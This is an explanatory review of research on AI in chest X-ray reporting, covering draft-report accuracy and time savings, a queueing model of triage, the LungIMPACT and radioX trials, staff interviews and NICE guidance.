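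| | Radiologists' reports | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omitted finding | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence with an error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Acceptable without changes | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The AI's rate of critical errors was about 50% higher than the radiologists', a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0057), although the researchers call the rates comparable. They also report that 97.7% of the radiologists' sentences and 97.4% of the AI's were free of errors. This comparison favors the AI because it doesn't count missing sentences as errors. Omissions may be the hardest errors to correct, since the radiologist has to notice something in the image that the draft doesn't mention.

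Acceptance rates also depend on how "acceptable" is defined. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a 2025 study in which seven thoracic radiologists accepted 88.4% of AI drafts and 89.2% of radiologists' reports if minor revisions were allowed. Without revisions, they accepted 66.8% and 75.7%. Yet the AI drafts were more sensitive to important abnormalities (81.2% against 59.4%), though less specific (81.0% against 93.6%). A reviewer's preference for one report therefore doesn't prove that it detects more disease.

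### Draft reports in practice

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI draft reports in clinical use across a system of 12 hospitals. Radiologists could open a draft in their usual reporting software and edit it. They compared 11,980 reports written this way, about four fifths of them on chest radiographs, with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the tool.

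Average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds with the tool, a drop of 29.4 seconds (margin of error 21.5). Radiologists in a control group who didn't use the tool showed no significant change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the hospitals is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop remained significant whichever single radiologist the researchers excluded.

The researchers put the total saving at just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per report. This is lower than the 29.4 seconds from a statistical model, which may weight the reports differently. Radiologists could choose whether to use the draft, and may have used it more often for straightforward images, a possibility that only a randomised study could rule out.

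The typical chest draft needed changes equal to 31% of its words. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in clinical accuracy between reports written with and without drafts. They rated 200 chest radiograph reports of each kind, too few to detect a small increase in serious errors. If such errors rose from 3.0% to 4.6%, as in Sharma and colleagues' comparison of unedited drafts, we would expect about six among the reports written without drafts and nine among those written with them. Radiologists later corrected 16 of the reports written without drafts and 17 of those written with them. This is mildly reassuring, although errors that nobody noticed would not have been corrected.

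The 2026 trial *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* did randomise its 20 junior radiologists. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist wrote a report with an AI draft and another independently wrote one without it. The drafts reduced average reporting time from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds. Expert reviewers also gave the AI-assisted reports slightly higher quality scores (4.36 against 4.12 out of 5).

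Both groups of radiologists reported on the same patients, but those with AI drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of them and those without in 36.1%. The researchers suggest that the AI made junior radiologists confident enough to turn a tentative diagnosis into a definite one. That helps patients only if the diagnosis is right. The researchers used the final hospital reports as their reference standard. Senior radiologists wrote those by revising the junior radiologists' reports, so a wrong AI suggestion could have influenced the standard.

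### Draft reports in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested draft reports from a model called AIRead with five radiologists and 758 chest radiographs, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. The systematic review gives average reading times of 34.2 seconds without drafts and 19.8 seconds with them. Sensitivity rose for several findings, for instance from 84.3% to 90.8% for widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. These gains are promising, but the corresponding author worked for the model's developer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

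In a later study led by Hong, five radiologists using AI drafts became faster, going from 25.8 seconds per image at the start to 19.3 at the end, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Over the same period, the share of drafts they accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They had AI drafts throughout, so adding AI can't explain the change. They may have become more skilled at checking drafts or less inclined to check them. Planting errors in the drafts would help distinguish these explanations, because radiologists who had only become more efficient should still catch the errors late in the experiment.

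Pellegrini and colleagues instead tested an AI that suggests the next words as the radiologist types. Three radiologists each reported on 50 radiographs with and without suggestions. Average writing time fell by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). One radiologist, who accepted 68% of the suggestions, was 27% faster with them, while another, who accepted 41%, was 9% slower, though the slowdown could be due to chance.

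They also report that AI cut writing time by 18.3% for reports that had taken long to write without it, but increased it by 12.7% for reports that had been quick. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, because the researchers sorted the reports by the same unaided times they used to calculate the changes. The result therefore doesn't show that AI helps most with complex cases.

### A model that writes out its reasoning

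*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest time saving, but from one of the smallest experiments. The model it tests describes each part of the radiograph before listing the abnormalities. Radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to report on an abnormal radiograph without AI and about 2.5 minutes with the model's full output. Normal radiographs took about the same time with or without AI, because radiologists already start from a template that needs few changes.

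Only two radiologists took part, and they read ten radiographs, eight of them abnormal. For each case, a radiologist dictated a report without AI. After a short distraction, she saw the same image with a list of the AI's labels. After another distraction, she saw it with the AI's full reasoning and a structured report that she could copy and edit. By then she had already examined the image twice and dictated her own report, so she would probably have been faster even without AI. The researchers tested the accuracy of the model's labels, but they didn't score the radiologists' final reports against a reference standard, so we don't know whether the faster reports were less accurate.

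The comparison between labels and full reasoning is based on questionnaires. The radiologists mostly disagreed that labels alone saved time, and mostly agreed that the full output did. Their confidence ratings were also about half a point higher on a five-point scale with the full output. But the full output included a ready-made report, which may have saved more time than the reasoning did. To separate the effects of the report and the reasoning, researchers could test labels and reasoning each with and without the report, in random order. They should also measure accuracy, as Spitzer and colleagues did when they compared formats of GPT-4 output.

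Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to CT scans in *NV-Reason-CT* and described a 50% reduction in average reported time in a study they call preliminary.

### Questionnaires about workload and trust

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental and physical demands, its time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. These ratings can reveal effects that reading times don't. A radiologist might work at the same speed with AI but feel less tired, or read faster but find it exhausting to check text for errors all day. Pellegrini and colleagues expected their tool to reduce mental effort, but they didn't ask about it in any of their five rating questions.

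Questionnaires are less reliable for things that researchers can measure directly. The radiologist who was 9% slower with Pellegrini's tool rated it 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed, as did the one who was 27% faster. The two radiologists who used the reasoning model largely agreed that it had not biased them toward wrong conclusions, but they could hardly have known, because a radiologist who notices that the AI has misled her will usually correct her report.

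Gaube and colleagues' experiment with advice labelled as coming from an AI showed that trust ratings have the same weakness. Researchers can learn more by asking for a rating after every case and comparing it with whether the AI was right. Radiologists whose trust falls when the AI is wrong have some ability to detect its errors, even if their average trust is high.

Written comments can also explain measured reading times. The radiologists in the reasoning study disliked labels because, after seeing a word such as "pneumothorax", they still had to find the abnormality in the image and describe it themselves.

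## Triage tools and the time patients wait

The only thing a triage tool changes is when a radiologist reads an image, so the main outcome to measure is how long patients wait, both those the tool flags and those it fails to flag.

### A queue with and without triage

Suppose one radiologist takes an average of 3 minutes to read an image and is busy 90% of the time. Images arrive at random, about 18 an hour, and reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most readings are short and a few are long. Write *S* for the average reading time and ρ for the share of time she is busy. If she reads images in the order they arrive, the average wait before she opens one is

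wait = ρS / (1 − ρ) = (0.9 × 3) / 0.1 = 27 minutes.

The wait is long even though the radiologist is idle 10% of the time, because images sometimes arrive in bunches and she needs a while to catch up.

Now suppose an AI tool flags a share *f* of the images, here 20%, and she always reads flagged images first, without interrupting a reading she has already begun. A flagged image waits only for the reading in progress and for any flagged images ahead of it:

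flagged wait = ρS / (1 − fρ) = 2.7 / 0.82 = 3.3 minutes.

An unflagged image also waits behind the other unflagged images, and behind any flagged ones that arrive in the meantime:

unflagged wait = ρS / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)] = 2.7 / (0.82 × 0.1) = 33 minutes.

The average wait over all images is still 27 minutes, because triage doesn't give the radiologist more time. Triage can raise the average if flagged images take longer to read. If a flagged image takes 5 minutes and the others take 2.5, the average wait rises from 30 minutes to 35, because more images wait behind the slow ones.

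If the tool flags eight of ten cancers, the average wait for the ten patients falls from 27 minutes to about 9, but the two whose cancers it misses wait 33 minutes, longer than they would without the tool. Unflagged images wait even longer if the tool flags too many others. If it flagged half of all images, the flagged ones would wait about 5 minutes and the unflagged ones 49.

The benefit also depends on how long the queue is to begin with.

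| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without triage (minutes) | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 27 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 95% | 57 | 3.5 | 70 |

With a triage tool, a radiologist who is busy half the time opens a flagged image only about a minute sooner. If she is busy 95% of the time, she opens it almost an hour sooner. An hour could be critical for a patient with a large pneumothorax, but it makes little difference to a patient with a suspected tumour who will then wait two weeks for a CT scan.

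### What LungIMPACT compared

The largest randomised test of chest radiograph triage is LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026). It ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which are organisations that run public hospitals. The patients were adults whose family doctor (GP) had requested a chest radiograph. The researchers analysed 93,326 radiographs after excluding 4,405 because of data problems or failed randomisation.

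The researchers randomised whole working days at each trust. On prioritisation days, the AI tool qXR sent an alert to the worklist for every radiograph it rated as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. On the other days it sent no alerts. In both groups, the person writing the report could see the AI's marks on the image. That person was either a radiologist or a reporting radiographer, who is trained to interpret X-rays as well as take them.

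The LungIMPACT trial tests prioritisation, not AI assistance. Clarke and Ndwandwe (2025), in *Health Economic Analysis Plan*, distinguish three arrangements: AI support when the radiograph is taken, AI support when someone reports it, and no AI. LungIMPACT randomised days between the first two, so if the AI's marks help radiologists find more tumours, they do so in both groups and the comparison can't measure this benefit. Woznitza and colleagues argue that a comparison with no AI would probably not show a meaningful difference either, but the trial had no group without AI, so it provides little support for this.

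### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

| Median time from radiograph to | With prioritisation | Without | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
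| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

The ratios compare geometric means, which are less sensitive to very long waits than ordinary averages are. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, 269 with prioritisation and 289 without, and cancer stage didn't differ significantly between the groups.

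The median time to CT is longer than the median time to diagnosis because the researchers counted every later CT, including scans that patients had months afterwards for unrelated reasons. They also looked separately at scans within 14 days, because they had found on manual review that scans after that point never resulted from the trial radiograph.

With that restriction, the median might not improve even if prioritisation led to earlier scans. Moving a scan from day 16 to day 12, for example, would add a fairly slow scan to the 14-day group. A better measure is the proportion of all patients scanned within 14 days, which was 3.4% (1,452 of 42,833) with prioritisation and 3.0% (1,314 of 44,112) without. If we treat patients as independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But this is one of many comparisons that someone could pick out after seeing the results, and the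 gap may reflect extra scans instead of earlier ones. The numbers of scans within 72 hours were almost equal (241 with prioritisation and 236 without).

For time to diagnosis, the confidence interval runs from about eight days faster to seven days slower. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-day reduction, and it gives good evidence against one that large. Reporting 13 hours faster would bring diagnosis forward by about half a day at most, which the trial could not have detected. The researchers' phrase "no impact" is therefore slightly too strong, although half a day out of 46 would hardly matter to a patient's health.

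### Why the 13 hours went no further

A lower median wait doesn't necessarily mean less waiting in total. Suppose three images would each wait 3 hours, but two are flagged and go ahead of the third, so the waits become 2, 2 and 5 hours. The median falls from 3 hours to 2 and the geometric mean falls to 2.7, but the average is still 3. LungIMPACT's medians could have fallen in the same way. The fastest quarter of reports took up to 15.8 hours without prioritisation and 6.6 with it, while the slowest quarter took at least 99 hours without it and 93 with it, so most of the gain was among images that staff already reported fairly quickly.

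The two groups may also have affected each other. The median wait was about two days, so many radiographs from an ordinary day would still be in the queue when a prioritisation day began, and newly flagged images could be reported before them. If that happened, the trial overstates how much faster reporting would become in a department that used the tool every day.

Even taken at face value, 34 hours is too slow to change what happens to most patients, because they have gone home by then. Someone has to contact them and arrange a CT, then a clinic appointment and often a biopsy. Under the NHS's recommended pathway for lung cancer, patients should have a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious radiograph, preferably on the same day. Of more than 93,000 radiographs in the trial, only 172 led to a same-day CT, 88 on prioritisation days and 84 on other days. Woznitza and colleagues give national medians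 of two days for a report on a chest radiograph requested by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT. In the statement by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, Woznitza said that the NHS "simply could not respond at the same pace".

Poor detection by the AI is a less likely explanation. It rated the radiograph as abnormal for 503 of the 558 patients with cancer (90%), so most of them could have benefited from having their radiographs read first. The abnormality it marked was not necessarily the tumour, but this doesn't matter for prioritisation.

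Under the US rules for triage software described earlier, evidence that clinicians review urgent images sooner can be enough to prove that a tool works. LungIMPACT illustrates why a hospital may not learn what it wants to know from that evidence.

### The earlier trial of immediate reporting

The researchers had reason to expect more, because immediate reporting by radiographers, without AI, had halved the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis in radioX, from 63 days to 32 (p = 0.03). Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) reported the trial in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*. It ran at one London hospital in 2017 and 2018 and randomised half-day sessions covering 8,682 radiographs that GPs had requested. A radiographer reported each image either before the patient left the department or within 24 hours, depending on the group.

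But the median reporting time was only one hour in the second group and zero hours in the immediate group. That difference can't by itself explain a month's difference in time to diagnosis. In the immediate group, staff also offered a same-day CT to every patient with a suspicious radiograph, while the patient was still in the building. Fifteen of the 49 patients with cancer had a same-day CT.

This makes the two trials easier to reconcile, because radioX changed what happened after the report, whereas LungIMPACT deliberately left that to each hospital's usual practice. LungIMPACT's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), told patients that on prioritisation days they might have to wait while staff checked their results and might then have a CT the same day. The 88 same-day scans suggest that this seldom happened.

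The size of the effect in radioX is also uncertain, because the estimate comes from 27 cancers in one group and 22 in the other, at one hospital. The slowest quarter of diagnoses took at least 70 days with immediate reporting and 78 without, a much smaller gap than between the medians. The researchers also replaced their planned main outcome, time to treatment, with time to diagnosis, because the diagnosis date is easier to establish. A neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, which mildly supports the result, but it had only 11 cancers.

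AI could still be useful in a pathway like radioX's, because few departments have the staff to report every radiograph while the patient waits. If a tool flagged 40% of radiographs (an invented figure) and these included 90% of the cancers, staff could report the flagged ones immediately and leave the rest for later. Woznitza and colleagues suggest a similar pathway, in which a person immediately reviews each radiograph the AI flags, and a confirmed abnormality leads to further tests. To find out whether the AI adds anything, researchers would have to give both groups the same access to same-day CT. Otherwise, they would again be unable to separate the effect of the software from that of the scan.

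### The interim result

In late 2024, LungIMPACT seemed to have found a benefit. Carey's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reports that Woznitza presented interim results from 68,647 radiographs at a radiology conference. The time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, a statistically significant difference. Carey describes this as 27% shorter, but the two figures differ by only 16%. Urgent referral took 10 days instead of 14. The time to diagnosis, based on 191 cancers, was slightly longer with prioritisation (33.5 days against 30), but the difference was not statistically significant.

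The final results replace these interim ones. The interim comparison used 2,750 CT scans and the final one 13,347, and the much shorter interim times suggest that many of the later scans were not yet in the data. An early analysis therefore overrepresents patients who had their scan quickly. According to Clarke and Ndwandwe's plan, the researchers also intended no interim analysis, and unplanned analyses of accumulating data make it more likely that a significant result will arise by chance. Part of the early difference may have been real, since the slightly larger number of patients scanned within 14 days is consistent with it. But among radiographs that staff had marked as needing a CT, the final median times were six days with prioritisation and seven without, and the ratio of geometric means was 1.02, so hardly any effect remained in the patients for whom it should have been clearest.

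### Where the AI and the report disagreed

The researchers also compared the AI's output with the final report for every radiograph in both groups. The AI and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 radiographs (30.3%). This figure probably understates how often the AI and an independent reader would differ, because the reporters had seen the AI's marks and may have changed some answers to match.

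Experienced thoracic radiologists or reporting radiographers then reviewed 26,505 of the disputed radiographs. They did not review the other 1,756 because the researchers had capped the number of reviews for common, less serious findings such as an enlarged heart.

| Reviewers' recommendation | Radiographs | Lung cancers later diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| No actionable finding | 21,511 | 57 |
| Suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
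| Lung nodule that needs a CT | 559 | 52 |
| Suspected other cancer | 52 | 5 |
| Other chest finding for a respiratory specialist | 488 | 11 |
| Finding outside the chest for hospital care | 146 | 0 |
| Finding for the GP to follow up | 3,077 | 21 |

The article's abstract gives 6,750 radiographs with actionable findings, or 23.9% of those in dispute. The six actionable categories in the table add up to only 4,994, or 18.8% of the 26,505 that someone reviewed. The difference, 1,756, is exactly the number that nobody reviewed. The abstract's figure therefore appears to come from subtracting the radiographs without an actionable finding from all 28,261 disputed ones, which counts every unreviewed radiograph as actionable. Some of them may have been, but the reviews support only 4,994. About three fifths of the 4,994 were findings for the GP, and 1,231 concerned a possible lung cancer or a nodule.

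The reporter may also have seen the actionable finding, because the disagreement could concern something else on the same image. For example, the AI and the reporter may both have found a tumour but disagreed about whether the heart was enlarged. Most of the 232 cancers in the second row must be cases like this, since the report was normal and the AI's output abnormal for only 53 of the 558 patients with cancer.

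The article also gives the AI's sensitivity and specificity, for instance 79% and 78% for nodules and 85% and 40% for opacities. These figures come only from the disputed radiographs, where the AI was most likely to be wrong. On the other 70% of radiographs, the AI and the report agreed about everything. The AI marked an opacity on 19,215 of the disputed radiographs, and the researchers classed 11,284 of those marks as false positives. The AI must therefore have flagged at least a fifth of all radiographs in the trial. That excludes flags on undisputed images, so the front of the queue was probably more crowded than in the worked example.

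The researchers also divided the patients with cancer by what the AI and the report had concluded.

| First radiograph | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Report abnormal, AI normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Report normal, AI abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Both normal | 33 | 177 days |

A faster report couldn't have helped the 53 patients in the third row if the reporter called their radiographs normal. If their tumours were visible, the AI would have been more useful as a second reader, provided the reporter took its findings seriously. But Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by the reporter. In other cases, the AI may have marked something unrelated to the tumour, or a shadow too faint to justify a CT. The researchers plan to study these patients in more detail.

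Triage could harm patients like the 22 in the second row, because the AI would have left them at the back of the queue. Their diagnosis took longer than when both were abnormal, but the difference could easily be due to chance (ratio 1.24, interval 0.83 to 1.84). These figures also combine days with and without prioritisation. A direct test of the harm would compare such patients across those days, but 22 patients are far too few for that.

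### How staff worked with the tool

In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) report 34 interviews with radiologists, radiographers and other staff at the five trusts, held before and after the tool arrived. The last interview was in January 2024, almost a year before the trial ended.

A systems designer at one hospital described the tool's output in the worklist as a simple column with a yes or no for each radiograph, much like the columns staff already used. Technical problems therefore seem unlikely to explain the disappointing result, at least at that hospital.

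The interviews offer better explanations. One department had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT to patients with abnormal radiographs, so its staff expected little benefit from triage. This matches the short queue in the first row of the worked example. A radiologist elsewhere described the opposite problem, a shortage of CT capacity, and compared it to squeezing a balloon, because scanning flagged patients the same day would delay others.

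Staff worried that the tool marked too many healthy radiographs as abnormal. Some radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected a false alarm, because they would be responsible if they dismissed it and it turned out to be right. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment suggested a similar fear of contradicting a permanent AI record. In Woznitza and colleagues' study, however, reporters said they quickly dismissed most false positives. Both accounts may be true of different people, but neither study measured how often staff went along with suspected false alarms or dismissed them.

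Stavropoulou and colleagues relied on what people told them and didn't observe anyone at work. They also couldn't interview staff at two sites that had decided not to take part, and the obstacles may have been greatest there. Clarke and Ndwandwe write that three of the eight planned trusts dropped out, mainly for logistical reasons.

### Other prospective studies

Woznitza and colleagues know of only one other randomised study of AI prioritisation for chest radiographs, a trial in Glasgow called RADICAL, which also uses qXR. Three groups of hospitals, which together take more than 76,000 outpatient chest radiographs a year, switched the software on at two-month intervals. In this *stepped-wedge* design, hospitals still waiting for the tool serve as a comparison for those already using it, and every hospital eventually gets it. The analysis has to allow for anything else that changed over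 the same months, such as staffing or the length of the CT queue.

RADICAL's results on time to CT would be especially useful because the Glasgow hospitals also changed how they recalled patients for a scan. So far, the published evidence consists mostly of opinions. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), Steel, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 16 staff before the software arrived and 14 of them again at least five months later. Staff thought that patients with suspicious radiographs now had a CT within a few days and that fewer such images lay in the backlog. Two patients with lung cancer also described rapid scans. These impressions could be right, but patients who move quickly are easier to notice than those who wait longer as a result.

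Some of the interviews concern patients whom triage gives lower priority. One radiologist had found several cancers that the software had missed, including significant nodules on images it rated as normal. Another had asked colleagues for a second opinion on lung roots that the radiologist would have passed as normal if the AI had not flagged them as abnormal. These consultations take up some of the time that triage is meant to free.

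Studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduced AI report larger gains. Woznitza and colleagues describe one in which the time from radiograph to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6, and another in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. Both hospitals had reorganised other parts of their service at the same time, and the second had added a radiologist and administrative staff, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. The same uncertainty applies to the hospital in NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*, where a radiographer says patients may now leave with both their X-ray and their CT done.

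### NICE's position and the national rollout

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has not recommended any AI tool for adults whose GP has requested a chest radiograph because of suspected lung cancer. NICE's *Recommendations* list 13 products, including qXR and ChestView, that need more research for this use. Hospitals that already use such software may continue, but only as part of a proper evaluation and alongside a clinician's review. Open questions include the software's effect on reporting time, the time to CT and diagnosis, and the number of people sent for CT. NICE's *Information for the public* adds that it is unclear whether prioritising some radiographs reduces the time to diagnosis.

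NICE last reviewed this guidance in February 2025, more than a year before LungIMPACT's results appeared, and will review it again if new evidence seems likely to change the recommendations. LungIMPACT largely answers the question about prioritisation, at least for one product in hospitals that change nothing else. It leaves open whether radiologists detect more cancers with the software, and whether any benefit would justify the cost.

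The government is moving faster than NICE. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care announced £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029, and called the technology proven (*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, 2026). The money is for AI as a second reader, not just for triage, so LungIMPACT doesn't directly contradict the plan. But the department's evidence is that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". That compares an average with the hardest cases. It also measures how quickly scans are analysed, which improved in LungIMPACT without leading to earlier diagnosis.
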